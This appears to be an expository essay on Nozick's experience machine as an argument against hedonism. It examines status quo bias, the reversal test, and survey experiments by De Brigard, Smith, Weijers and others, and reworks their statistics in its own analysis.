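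Bramble's reconstruction takes as its premise the judgment that plugging in would not be best for a person, so it does not depend on any explanation of why people refuse. Nozick gives no argument for this judgment and relies on his readers to find it plausible. Readers can question his three reasons why the machine is worse and still judge that it is worse.

A reader can also skip the choice and ask whether it would be best for a friend or a stranger to spend her life in a machine that in fact never breaks down. Bramble says most people who ask themselves this answer no, though he cites no survey.

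The judgment has to be about well-being alone, which is hard to ensure. A reader who thinks it wrong to abandon one's friends might mistake that moral view for a judgment that the person who plugs in is worse off. Bramble says that the matter is "hardly resolved" but that most commentators think we can tell the two judgments apart.

### Refusing because one already rejects hedonism

Feldman and the philosopher Alex Barber also object that someone who believes hedonism is false would refuse the machine even if hedonism were true.

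Suppose hedonism is true but Anna has never believed it. She thinks she would miss out on real friendship in the machine, so she turns down a life that would be better for her. Her refusal is good evidence of what she believes about well-being, but it does not show that her belief is correct.

Anna's case is a counterexample to the deduction, because everyone could be like her. The objection is a bigger problem for the inference to the best explanation. If most people already disbelieve hedonism, they will probably refuse whether or not it is true. P(R | V) and P(R | H) are then nearly equal, and the refusals are almost no evidence against hedonism. A defender could reply that people may disbelieve hedonism because they have noticed from experience that things other than pleasure are good for them. That argument relies on people's beliefs about well-being, and their choices about the machine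 add little to it.

Bramble's argument still holds because it starts from people's belief that plugging in would be worse, not from their refusal to plug in. A hedonist could fairly accuse him of assuming what he is trying to prove if people held this belief only because they had already rejected hedonism. But Bramble notes that even some people sympathetic to hedonism have admitted to finding it intuitive that plugging in would not be best, and they cannot have inferred this from a rejection of hedonism.

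Nozick asked readers who would plug in to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse, and whether they had changed their minds only after reflecting that nothing but experience could matter. If so, their first impulse is some evidence against the view that only experience matters, much as an unexpected measurement is evidence against a physicist's theory.

The direct judgment is therefore the best basis for premise 2. It is already a judgment about how good a life is, so we don't have to infer that from people's choices. A hedonist can still argue, however, that fear or habit has distorted the judgment.

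### What the machine lacks

The philosopher Kieran Setiya calls the person in the machine a victim, and says that you would not want someone you love "to be imprisoned in a vat, alone forever, duped". His description combines several complaints, and a different machine could avoid some of them. For example, a user who can leave whenever she likes is not imprisoned, and one who remembers plugging in is not deceived about where she is.

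Nozick described a person who is deceived without any machine, to show that deception matters on its own. We would not want our children to have a very satisfying life if critics and friends only pretended to admire their art, their partners had secret affairs, and their own children detested them, even if they never found out. Someone living this life has a body, makes real paintings and meets real people. But his enjoyment depends on believing that others admire him, and he wants them to actually admire him.

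True beliefs alone would not connect a user of the machine to reality. Suppose the machine's script includes the news that a user's sister has had a baby, and by coincidence her sister has. The user's belief is true, but she would have believed it even if there had been no baby. Nozick thought that knowledge has to track the facts, and that this connection is part of what we value. He also wanted the connection to work in both directions, so that we respond to reality and change it.

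Nozick also wanted people to actually choose freely, and he thought a person on the machine would make no choices. Bramble points out that this depends on the machine's design. It could give its user better apparent options and let her choose among them, instead of playing a life like a videotape.

This would also answer much of Nozick's complaint that a person in the machine is an indeterminate blob. A user who keeps telling her simulated colleagues awkward truths, when lying would be easier, shows something like honesty, although the machine still gives her no one to be honest with.

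A hedonist might argue that the machine is bad because it leaves out some pleasures. Perhaps no machine could provide the pleasures of free action, or those of love, because simulated companions would lack the subtle expressions and gestures of real people. Hedonism would then not imply that plugging in is best. Bramble replies that the missing pleasures would have to be so valuable that all the other pleasures in the machine could not make up for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the proposal contradicts Nozick's stipulation that the machine provides the pleasure of loving and being loved.

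The proposal would not reassure anyone worried about a hedonistic AI either, because it makes the case against the machine depend on the state of technology. Once simulated friends became convincing enough, the AI would have a reason to plug people in.

### A shared world without a script

Nozick thought the machine is distressing partly because each person is alone in their illusion. He therefore imagined a version that gives everyone the same illusion and coordinates their experiences. He found this version perhaps less objectionable, but "objectionable nevertheless". He wrote that sharing a world might be one sign that it is actual, but does not guarantee it.

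In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual worlds are real rather than illusory, and that the objects in them are real digital objects. In his view, the problem with Nozick's machine is that its experiences are scripted and solitary.

Chalmers's position is persuasive for some activities. Suppose two people meet in a shared simulation, talk for years, and help each other through a bereavement. Each responds to what the other says, so it is hard to deny that they are friends. A novel written in the simulation can have real readers, and a proof worked out there is still a proof. But a woman who seems to climb Everest in the simulation has not climbed it, and a meal she cooks there will not feed anyone outside.

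Some of Nozick's objection therefore still applies to a shared, unscripted world. Its users are deceived if the machine makes them forget that they entered, although the designers could let them remember. They also live in a world that people made, which matters to those who want contact with something deeper. These are much weaker grounds for premise 2 than the complaint that a person has no friends and has done nothing.

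Attitudes to virtual things may be changing too. A post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog cites a friend of the author who is involved in investing in digital tokens of artworks. The friend says many younger people no longer see a sharp distinction between the real and the virtual, and would treat such a token as the virtual equivalent of the original. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the possibility that most people will one day stop preferring reality to the machine. The value of reality would look like a poor explanation of why people refuse now if their preference changed only because they had grown used to the technology. But if they had come to agree with Chalmers that virtual things are real, they might care about reality as much as ever.

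Suppose two simulations feel exactly the same to the woman inside, but her closest friend is another person in the first and a program that feels nothing in the second. According to hedonism, the two lives are equally good for her. Anyone who thinks the first life is better for her has to count something she cannot feel.

### How much contact with reality would have to be worth

A judgment against the machine also says something about how valuable contact with reality is, since the machine offers more pleasure. If the two goods simply add up, life outside is better only when

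c > p_m − p_r

where c is the value of contact with reality, p_m is the pleasure of life in the machine, and p_r is the pleasure of life outside. Suppose a person's average pleasure would be 9 out of 10 in the machine and 6 outside. Contact with reality then has to be worth more than 3 points to her. For someone whose average outside is 1, it has to be worth more than 8. So a person can consistently think that she would be worse off in the machine and that someone much less happy would be better off there.

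The thought experiment leaves open how much of a good life is pleasure. The life outside the machine is also fairly pleasant, so preferring it tells us little about what a real life without any pleasure would be worth. Kraut (2024) says people generally take the machine to reveal "the minor importance" of the experiential components of well-being, but that conclusion is too strong. Nozick was more careful. He called happiness "only a small part of the interesting story", but admitted he was guessing from how little he thought about happiness. He also didn't object to using the machine for a while, for the pleasure or to learn something.

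Nozick separately argued that people will give up some happiness for other things. He compared two lives with the same total happiness, one in which it steadily rises and one in which it steadily falls. He thought most of us would prefer the rising life, even if it contained slightly less happiness overall. A hedonistic objective that adds up pleasure over time would score the two lives equally if their totals were equal, and would choose the falling life if its total were any higher. But the experience machine could provide a rising life, so the argument counts against simply adding up pleasure and does not show that reality matters.

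### How philosophers received the argument

For decades, many philosophers treated the experience machine as decisive. Weijers lists 28 authors and pairs of authors, writing between 1980 and 2011, who stated or implied that it is a knockdown refutation of hedonism or of a wider class of mental state theories. He calls the list "just a sample". Silverstein complained in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) that most philosophers consider hedonism "just long enough to dismiss it".

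This agreement is weaker evidence than the long list suggests, because philosophers may have picked up the verdict from their textbooks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the end of the consensus to about 2010, but says the old confidence is still common among philosophers who do not specialize in the subject.

The argument is still used against hedonism, for example in a short paragraph of *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have well-being. They write that many of us judge that life in the machine would be considerably worse for us than life outside it. The objection from Barber and Feldman does not affect this version because it relies on a direct judgment about well-being.

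Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the argument supports both desire theories and objective list theories, on which things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. Its support for desire theories is doubtful, because on those theories people who want to enter the machine would be better off inside.

The Practical Ethics post calls the objection a distraction, partly because it also applies to theories other than hedonism. That is a fair complaint against philosophers who use the objection to dismiss hedonism alone, but sharing a fault with other theories does not make hedonism more plausible.

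## The case that people refuse because they prefer things as they are

Plugging in means leaving reality, but also one's home, work and everyone one knows, and Nozick's question does not separate these. A person could refuse simply because plugging in would be a change. If many people refuse for that reason, their refusals support premise 2 much less than they seemed to.

### Status quo bias

The economist Jack Knetsch tested whether people prefer what they already have. Students filled out a short questionnaire and received a reward right away. One group got mugs and the other got chocolate bars. All of them could then swap by raising a card marked "Trade", but about 90 percent kept the reward they had.

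The students got their rewards at random, so about half of them should have wanted to swap, however popular mugs were. For example, if 80 percent of students prefer mugs, 20 percent of the mug group and 80 percent of the chocolate group have the reward they like less, which is half of all the students if the groups are the same size.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They are not sure that the mug experiment is an example, because the students may have grown fond of their rewards, and keeping something you are fond of is not a mistake.

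Fondness is a less likely explanation for another of their examples, a survey of electricity customers in California. Some customers had much more reliable service than others, and researchers asked both groups to choose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose the combination they already had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 5.8 percent chose the reliable service and 58.3 percent chose to keep what they had, although few of them can have been fond of power cuts.

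Psychologists trace part of status quo bias to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, puts the ratio at about two to one. To enter the machine, a person would have to give up the life she knows for one she has only heard described, so loss aversion should make her reluctant.

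### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect status quo bias in debates about human enhancement. Many people think that a medically safe method of raising intelligence would do more harm than good. The reversal test examines such a judgment in steps:

1. Take a quantity that somebody thinks it would be bad to increase, such as human intelligence.
2. Ask whether it would be good to decrease it instead.
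3. If the answer is again no, the person is committed to thinking that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. Ask for a reason to believe this.
5. If the person has none, suspect status quo bias.

The test relies on probability. A quantity such as intelligence could have a wide range of values, and only a few of them are better than the values just above and below them. It would be a coincidence if our current value were one of those few.

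Sometimes there is good reason to think the present value is the best one. Evolution, for example, has probably brought the ratio of heart size to body size close to its best value. In other cases a different value would be better, but the difficulty of changing would outweigh the benefit. The United States may be right to keep its old units of measurement for this reason. A change might also risk great harm for a small likely gain. The test therefore moves the burden of proof to the defender of the status quo without showing that the defender is wrong.

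Bostrom and Ord add a second test for people who object that change itself has drawbacks. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and everyone takes a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to cancel the effect. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they have ever been unless they do something to prevent it. Hardly anyone would put the poison back. But the outcome is the same as if people had enhanced themselves, so those who would leave the water clean have little reason to object to enhancement.

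One could apply the first test to Nozick's machine by treating contact with reality as the quantity being changed. The opposite of plugging in would be a change that gave a person more contact with reality and less pleasure, such as a drug that removed every comforting illusion about her talents and her friends' opinion of her. If she refused both the machine and the drug, she would have to explain why her present mixture of truth and illusion is the best one.

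She could probably do so. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one. Entering the machine is a very large change, since it removes nearly all of a person's contact with the world. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed one way of meeting its burden of proof.

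### Waking up in the machine

Nozick's critics have mostly used another kind of reversal, which keeps the same two options but changes which one the reader already has. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Reversal test* distinguishes this kind from Bostrom and Ord's test and gives an everyday example. Someone thinking of moving to a new city can imagine that she already lives there and ask whether she would move to the city where she really lives.

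Adam Kolber in 1994 and Joshua Greene in 2001 independently applied this idea to the experience machine by asking whether people who learned that they were already in it would choose to leave. In Greene's version, the reader can end her program or continue it, and if she continues, her friends, loved ones and projects will all still be there.

Kolber thought that many people who would refuse to plug in would also refuse to unplug if they were already inside. If so, they favour whichever life they are already living. He argued that Nozick cannot draw a conclusion about value from the refusal to plug in without a reason to trust people outside the machine more than people inside it.

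The reversed question is useful because it separates two explanations that make the same prediction about Nozick's original question.

| What people care about | Original question: would they plug in? | Reversed question: would they leave the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with reality above all | No | Yes |
| Only pleasure | Yes | Only if they expect real life to be more pleasant |
| Keeping the life they have | No | No |

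If most people answered no to both questions, a love of reality could not fully explain why they refuse to plug in. But Kolber and Greene had not surveyed anyone and were guessing at the answers.

### De Brigard's experiments

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) challenges the assumption that people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality over virtual experiences. He put the reversed question to students while he was a graduate student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, they were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, so few of them can have known what the textbooks said about Nozick.

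In the story they read, a stranger comes to the door on a Saturday morning and tells you that your brain is connected to an experience machine and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), a blog post, quotes part of what follows. The stranger says that any unpleasantness you have felt was only a preface to greater pleasure, like waiting in a long line for concert tickets. But there has been a mistake: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." He apologizes and says you can either stay connected, with your memory of the conversation removed, or go back to your real life.

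De Brigard varied what the students learned about that real life. In one version they were prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia. In another they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. A neutral version gave no description. Each of these three versions went to 24 students. He also tested a second neutral version, which stressed that life outside would be very different from the life they had known.

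| Real life outside the machine | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| A maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| A rich artist's life in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| No description | 54% | 46% |
| No description, except that it is very different | 41% | 59% |

De Brigard concluded that people are averse to giving up the life they have been experiencing, whether that life is real or virtual. This aversion would also explain why they turn down Nozick's offer, so he thinks their refusal is not evidence that they value being in touch with reality.

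The last version matters because students who heard nothing about real life could imagine it as they liked. Some may have assumed that they would wake up to the same family and the same job, so leaving would hardly have been a change. When De Brigard ruled this out, the share who stayed rose from 46 to 59 percent, as he would predict. But with a group of only 24, a gap of 13 points could easily be due to chance, however many students answered the other version.

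The other percentages are also imprecise. In the prison version, 3 of 24 students chose reality, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 32 percent by the exact binomial method. In the version with no description, 13 of 24 chose reality, and the interval is about 33 to 74 percent. Because that interval includes 50 percent, De Brigard's data cannot show whether most people would leave the machine if they knew nothing about the life outside.

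### A misleading contrast

Many accounts of this research compare the 84 percent of people who chose reality when asked Nozick's question with the 13 percent who did when asked De Brigard's reversed version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, writes that the share choosing reality "dropped significantly to 13%" when people imagined being already connected. It does not mention that these people were choosing between the machine and a prison.

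The two numbers also come from different studies. De Brigard never tested Nozick's original question, and the 84 percent comes from *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, in which Weijers surveyed first-year students in New Zealand. Weijers makes the same comparison but warns that it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the samples and experimental conditions.

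The prison is a more serious problem than the samples. Nozick had set dire alternatives aside, and nearly everyone would expect a maximum security prison to be miserable. A hedonist would stay in the machine to avoid it, but someone who values reality highly might also stay because she doesn't value it enough to spend her life in a cell, and someone else might stay just to keep the life she has. Because all three would make the same choice, the result doesn't show which of them the students resembled.

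The neutral version is closer to Nozick's question, since neither says that life outside is unusually bad. Using it narrows the gap from 71 points to 30 (84 percent against 54), which is still large and unlikely to be due to sampling error alone. If the two groups of students were otherwise alike, merely telling people that they are already in the machine makes many of them less inclined to choose reality.

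We can use these figures to guess roughly what people would choose if neither life were familiar. Suppose familiarity adds as much support for reality in Nozick's question as it adds for the machine in De Brigard's. Without that bias, the share choosing reality would be halfway between the two results, at about 69 percent, or about 62 percent using the version that stressed how different real life would be. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, since the two questions differ in other ways, but they show how the bias could be strong and a majority could still prefer reality without it.

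According to the EA Forum's entry, the experiments have on the whole vindicated Kolber and Greene's guess that most people would answer no to both questions. This overstates De Brigard's results, because at least half of the students chose to leave the machine in two of his four versions. His results do fit Kolber's more modest claim that many people would stay.

### What the preference for the familiar leaves unexplained

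About half of the students left the machine for Monaco or for a life they knew nothing about, and 41 percent left for a life they knew would be very different. If people cared only about keeping the life they have, nobody would have left in any version, so some of them must have wanted something else.

The students' choices also depended on what they were told about their real life. If they cared only about keeping the status quo, they should have been as likely to leave for a prison as for a life with no description, since both would replace the life they knew. Thirteen students chose reality when it was not described, and three did when it was a prison. If the two versions had the same underlying rate of leaving, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in only about one in 200 experiments.

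Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, thinks the results fit people who hold that pleasure and reality are both good for us, but that pleasure counts for more. Such people would stay in the machine to avoid prison, because they would lose too much pleasure by leaving, and would be more willing to leave for a pleasant life in Monaco. This reading is plausible, but a hedonist could also explain the difference between prison and Monaco by the difference in pleasure. A hedonist would have more trouble explaining why no more students chose to leave when promised wealth in Monaco than when promised nothing. With 24 students in each group, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

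It helps to add the pull of the familiar to the earlier comparison between c, the value of contact with reality, and p_m − p_r, the extra pleasure in the machine. Let s be the extra weight a person gives to whichever life she already has. She will refuse to plug in when

c + s > p_m − p_r

and, if she is already in the machine, she will leave only when

c > p_m − p_r + s

Suppose, as before, that life gives 9 points of pleasure in the machine and 6 outside, and that two women, Anna and Beth, both give the familiar life an extra 4 points. Anna gives no weight to contact with reality, so her c is 0, while Beth gives it 5 points. Both refuse to plug in, because the machine offers only 3 more points of pleasure, and staying out is worth an extra 4 points to Anna and 9 to Beth. If they were already in the machine, both would refuse to leave, since leaving would require c to be more than 7. They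 make the same choices even though Beth values contact with reality more than the 3 points of pleasure she would give up for it and Anna does not value it at all.

So even someone who answers no to both questions may care a great deal about reality. Her answers show only that her preference for the familiar is stronger than the difference between the other things she weighs. Kazez (2012) makes the same point in *Experience Machine Survey*, arguing that status quo bias could dominate people's reactions even if they also want contact with reality.

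Anna and Beth would answer some versions of the question differently. If the real life were as pleasant as the machine, at 9 points, Beth would leave because 5 is more than 4, and Anna would still stay. The Monaco version comes closest to this, and half the students left. Those students were not necessarily like Beth, because a student who cared only about pleasure might have expected to enjoy Monaco much more than her present life. If the real life had a pleasure of 1, as it might be in a prison, both women would stay, which is why the prison version is the least informative of the four.

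The objection works against Nozick as well as De Brigard. If refusing to leave the machine does not show that people are indifferent to reality, then refusing to enter it does not show that they value reality, since Anna refuses too.

### Whether the question is a fair reversal

Kazez, a philosopher, also argues that De Brigard's question does not simply reverse Nozick's. Nozick offers people the life of their dreams if they switch, while De Brigard's neutral versions offer them nothing in particular. When nothing tempts people to switch, a preference for the status quo has more influence on their answer, so finding that preference in De Brigard's cases does not show that it was equally strong in Nozick's.

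She therefore wrote a version in which people learn that they plugged in ten years ago and chose a program called "normal life". Trustworthy scientists tell them that their dreams will come true if they unplug. In the Monaco version, people also have a reason to leave, but not everybody dreams of being a rich artist. A student who wants to work as a surgeon near her parents may think that life would do little to make up for what she would lose.

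In the discussion under her post, Kazez wonders whether even her own version reverses Nozick's question correctly. Nozick asks people whether they would give up reality for pleasure, so the true reversal might be to ask people in the machine whether they would give up pleasure for reality. The offer would then be unusual knowledge and achievement outside the machine, rather than unusual happiness.

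Kazez also proposed a question in which both options are new. A benefactor will pay either for a luxurious trip to Antarctica, with some risk of rough seas, or for a flawless simulated trip that you will later remember as real. She predicted that almost everyone would want to go to Antarctica. But the trip is short, and someone might insist on a real holiday without thinking that a whole life in the machine would be bad for her.

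Other details of De Brigard's story may have influenced the answers. The stranger says that past troubles are a preface to greater pleasure, which gives a hedonist a reason to stay, so some of those who stayed may have been choosing pleasure rather than familiarity. The mistake in the story might also encourage people to leave. Linus Broström, commenting on Kazez's post, notes that people who were forced into the machine seem to have a reason to undo it just because they were wronged. A student might also leave because she thinks her place in the machine belongs to someone else.

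In a post, the McConnell Center praises De Brigard for removing a common worry about Nozick's version, that a person who plugs in would abandon people who depend on her. But his reversed version raises a similar worry about unplugging, because everyone the student knows is in the life she would be leaving. Basil Smith, a critic of the experiments, thinks this difference exaggerates the apparent bias.

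### Replies from the defenders of the explanation

Weijers, who at first accepted status quo bias as the best explanation, considers two ways in which a preference for the familiar might be rational. The first is that computers crash, so it might be sensible to stay out of a machine that runs your whole life. Weijers grants that this would be a good reason to refuse a real offer. But Nozick stipulates that the machine works, so a reader who still worries about a breakdown is weighing something irrelevant.

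The other appeals to relationships. It may be rational for someone in the machine to prefer her friends there to strangers in reality. Weijers agrees and thinks this helps hedonists, because it means the life we experience can matter more to us than a real one. He is right that such a person does not put reality above everything else. But if she stays because she loves her husband, and would refuse an equally pleasant program with a different husband, she is not choosing for pleasure alone, so her choice would count against hedonism too.

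De Brigard can accept much of this, because he set out to show only that the refusals could have an explanation other than Nozick's. If familiarity accounts for many of them, they are weak evidence that reality is good for us in itself. The students who chose reality in the neutral versions pose a problem for the stronger claim that nobody values reality for its own sake, which he does not need to defend.

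De Brigard (2025) returns to the subject in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and names risk aversion alongside status quo bias as a possible influence on people's choices. This makes his explanation more flexible, because a person can dislike uncertainty without being attached to her present life. An undescribed reality is more uncertain than either a program she knows or a stated career in Monaco, so risk aversion should have made students more willing to leave for Monaco than for the undescribed life. They were not, although the groups were too small to rule out such an effect.

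De Brigard also points out that people find meaning and fulfilment in existing virtual environments such as Second Life, an online world where users build places and meet through animated figures. This is good evidence that simulated experiences need not feel empty. It is weaker evidence that reality does not matter, because Second Life users, unlike people in Nozick's machine, know that the world is virtual, can log off whenever they like, and spend much of their time with other real people.

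## What later surveys found about why people refuse

Basil Smith suspected that many of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine to avoid losing everyone they knew. In *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011), he tried versions of the reversed question with and without that loss.

### Leaving everyone behind

In both of Smith's versions, life outside is as pleasant as life in the machine. One version specifies that people who leave must find new friends and get used to a new place. According to *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 71 percent of respondents stayed in the machine. In De Brigard's closest version, which stressed how different life outside would be, 59 percent stayed.

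According to Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Smith's other version removes the loss of relationships by having people return to a reality where their friends and everything else have been recreated exactly as before. Weijers concluded from Smith's results that this loss may significantly exaggerate the status quo bias in De Brigard's study, though he thought a real bias remained.

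Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, takes Smith to mean that people rationally hold on to things they value, such as people and places. But the version without the loss also has a weakness, because the answer to it can't show whether someone would give up any pleasure for reality. The two lives feel the same and only one is real, so even a very slight interest in reality is enough to make someone leave.

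Smith's respondents came from two countries and a range of backgrounds, while De Brigard's were all students. Weijers takes the similarity of their answers as some evidence that students are fairly representative. He thinks most of the 12-point gap could come from Smith's extra emphasis on starting anew. That is plausible, but because the surveys differed in wording as well as respondents, their similar percentages are only weak evidence that the two groups are alike.

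Smith also doubted that any survey could settle the matter, because respondents do not feel what they would feel in front of a real machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that calm respondents are likely to judge more rationally. This is a good reply if the survey is meant to collect judgments about well-being, but it is less convincing if the refusals are meant to show what people care about, because then it matters what they would actually do.

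### How many people refuse Nozick's offer

Weijers's figure of 84 percent refusing Nozick's 1974 offer comes from surveys he handed out in August 2012 in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven scenarios, chose an answer and briefly explained it. Since only 79 students read Nozick's version, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 90 percent. The philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly.

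Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested a shorter version in which the machine produces only pleasurable experiences, and 71 percent of participants refused. The lower figure could be due to differences in the wording or the participants. Nozick was still right that most people turn down something like his offer.

### The reasons people wrote down

Many of Weijers's students gave reasons Nozick had tried to exclude. About 34 percent of those who refused showed imaginative resistance, meaning they did not accept what the thought experiment stipulates. For example, some doubted that the machine would work or make them feel as good as promised. About 9 percent complained about having to leave the machine every two years.

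Weijers attributed another 10 percent of the refusals to overactive imagination, meaning that people added frightening details or exaggerated the ones they had read. His examples include students who found the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it. This objection is stronger for students who wrote "unnatural", since they may have meant that they wanted a real life, than for students who were only afraid of the electrodes.

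By a rough calculation, the mistakes visible in the written reasons explain only a small part of the majority for refusing. Of the 66 students who refused, about 22 showed imaginative resistance and about 7 showed overactive imagination. If we discard all 29 and keep everyone who accepted, 37 refusals remain against 13 acceptances, so 74 percent still refuse. If we also discard the 6 or so who disliked the exits, assuming none of them are among the 29, 70 percent still refuse.

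The written reasons may not be the real ones. Weijers admits that some students may have rejected the machine on instinct and then looked for an explanation. He thinks their answers are still informative, because they match the distractions that philosophers had predicted. About 12 percent of those who refused gave no informative reason.

Weijers and Unger (2017), in *Deconstructive Replication*, propose a way to use people's stated reasons for refusing without fully trusting them. Researchers sort the reasons, rewrite the scenario to remove the problems they reveal, and test it again. If the new wording produces fewer confused answers, the original reasons were a useful guide. By this measure, at least 39 percent of the answers to Nozick's wording were unfit for the purpose, compared with at least 23 percent for Weijers's rewritten version. Weijers and Unger also suggest that researchers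 should not sort the answers to their own surveys, which seems wise because a word like "unnatural" can fit either category.

### Changing the question one step at a time

Weijers wrote each scenario to change something that might distort people's judgment. In his version of Nozick's offer, the machine is permanent, with no exits every two years. The respondent has tried one before and remembers an unpredictable series of remarkable experiences. While inside, she seemed to make her own decisions and sometimes faced grief or struggled for a goal, so the machine does not sound like endless, monotonous bliss. About 34 percent accepted this offer for themselves, compared with 16 percent for Nozick's wording.

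He then asked other students whether a stranger called Boris should accept the same offer. This time 43 of 82, or 52 percent, said he should. People often judge more calmly when they have nothing to lose themselves, and students deciding for Boris didn't have to imagine electrodes in their own heads.

The last version, which Rowland reproduces in full, was meant to remove the status quo. In it, Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones outside it. He now has to choose one life or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Respondents must assume that the machine always works perfectly, ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, and say what is best for Boris himself.

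Of the 77 students who read this version, 42 (55 percent) recommended the machine. Neither life is more familiar to Boris, so a preference for the familiar should no longer favour reality. But the share recommending the machine was only 2 points higher than when Boris had simply received an offer. If the change had no effect, an increase at least that large would appear by chance about 46 percent of the time (one-tailed p = 0.457).

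Weijers found a larger difference in an earlier run in 2011, which tested nearly the same two scenarios on first-year philosophy and business students at Victoria University of Wellington. When Boris had received an ordinary offer, 45 of 93 students (48 percent) recommended the machine, compared with 75 of 124 (60 percent) when he had already spent half his life inside it. The 12-point difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

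The 2011 scenarios said that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", while the 2012 scenarios said they only felt as if they did. But within each year, both versions of the question used the same wording on this point, so this difference does not obviously explain why the status quo mattered more in 2011.

The two results are imprecise enough to be compatible. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined increase of about 8 points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −2 to 18. Giving Boris a history in the machine may therefore have had a moderate effect or none.

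In his 2018 slides, Weijers gives a different breakdown under the heading "2011/2014". He attributes 16 points to the better wording, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralizing the status quo. The last figure is the same size as the 2011 difference but does not fit the 2012 students' results, in which the three steps were about 18, 18 and 2 points. The slides alone therefore make the status quo's effect look more reliable than the data support.

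The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the final 55 percent as evidence of status quo bias because it is so much higher than the share who accept Nozick's offer. Among the 2012 students, however, nearly all of the rise came before Boris had any history in the machine. The encyclopedia argues more convincingly that choosing for a stranger also weakens the bias, since the respondent's own life is no longer at stake. If that whole step were due to status quo bias, the bias would account for about 20 points in total.

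But people may choose differently for Boris for reasons other than a preference for leaving things as they are. A woman who would refuse the machine because she loves her sister has no such reason to keep Boris out of it. She may also imagine that his life is duller than hers, or hesitate to impose her ideals on him and choose the option that will at least make him happy.

The order of the changes may also matter. Weijers first rewrote the scenario, then made it about a stranger, Boris, and then gave Boris a history in the machine. If people had read about their own lives divided between the machine and reality, that history might have shifted their answers by far more than 2 points, because people care more about their own habits than about Boris's. A study that used every combination of the changes could test this.

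Even the last version does not show that most people favour the machine, because with 77 students the confidence interval runs from about 43 to 66 percent. Boris also has much more pleasure to gain in the machine, and when Rowland made the two lives equally pleasant, fewer than 10 percent chose the machine for him. Weijers himself concludes only that his last scenario is relatively free of bias and that it gives no strong evidence for or against mental state theories.

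### Replacing the machine with a pill

Hindriks and Douven thought people might respond differently to a less artificial and less invasive offer. When they replaced the machine with an "experience pill", acceptance rose from 29 to 53 percent. They also tested a pill that improves a person's overall functioning.

The pill changes more than the equipment, so the 24-point rise is not simply the share of people who were put off by tanks and electrodes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the pill makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive, rather as amphetamines do. Someone who takes it still sees her real friends and works at her real job, but her feelings may no longer fit her circumstances. She might feel cheerful at a funeral, for example.

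The machine and the pill both offer pleasure, but people who use the machine give up reality, while people who take the pill give up appropriate feelings. Someone who values reality as much as Nozick did could refuse the machine and take the pill. He too would therefore have predicted that more people would accept the pill than the machine, so this result cannot show how much of the resistance to the machine is discomfort with technology. To measure that, researchers would need to ask about a pill that put people into a simulated world.

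The 47 percent who refused the pill are harder to explain on a simple version of either side's view. They turned down pleasure even though they could have kept their friends and work. Perhaps they wanted their feelings to fit the facts, but people also distrust drugs, and many would worry about addiction no matter how the scenario was described.

### When friends and family have machines of their own

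Weijers returned to Smith's question in an unpublished study he presented in 2018. He recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used attention tests to catch careless answers. All the participants had at least a high school education.

The scenario is set in 2062. You are riding a "hovertube" to town and have been offered a permanent place in an experience machine. Life inside is vastly more enjoyable, free of illness and disability, and as long as your life outside would have been. Each machine serves one person, so you would meet no real people, only improved versions of your favourite people and some interesting new ones. Asked what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on anyone else, 42 percent of 140 people said they should accept.

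Weijers calls this scenario "basically a clean version of Nozick's original" and was impressed that nearly half wanted to connect. That is somewhat higher than the 34 percent of New Zealand students who accepted his earlier rewritten offer. The Americans may have liked the machine more, but the wording could also explain the difference, because their version promised perfect health and familiar faces, which the New Zealand students may not have imagined.

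A separate group of 101 people read the same scenario, with the addition that all their family, friends and dependents had already decided to enter machines of their own. Participants would have no further contact with these people whether or not they entered a machine, but inside it they would experience being with improved versions of them. In this group, 68 percent accepted, 26 points more than with the original scenario. The 95 percent interval for the increase runs from about 14 to 38 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

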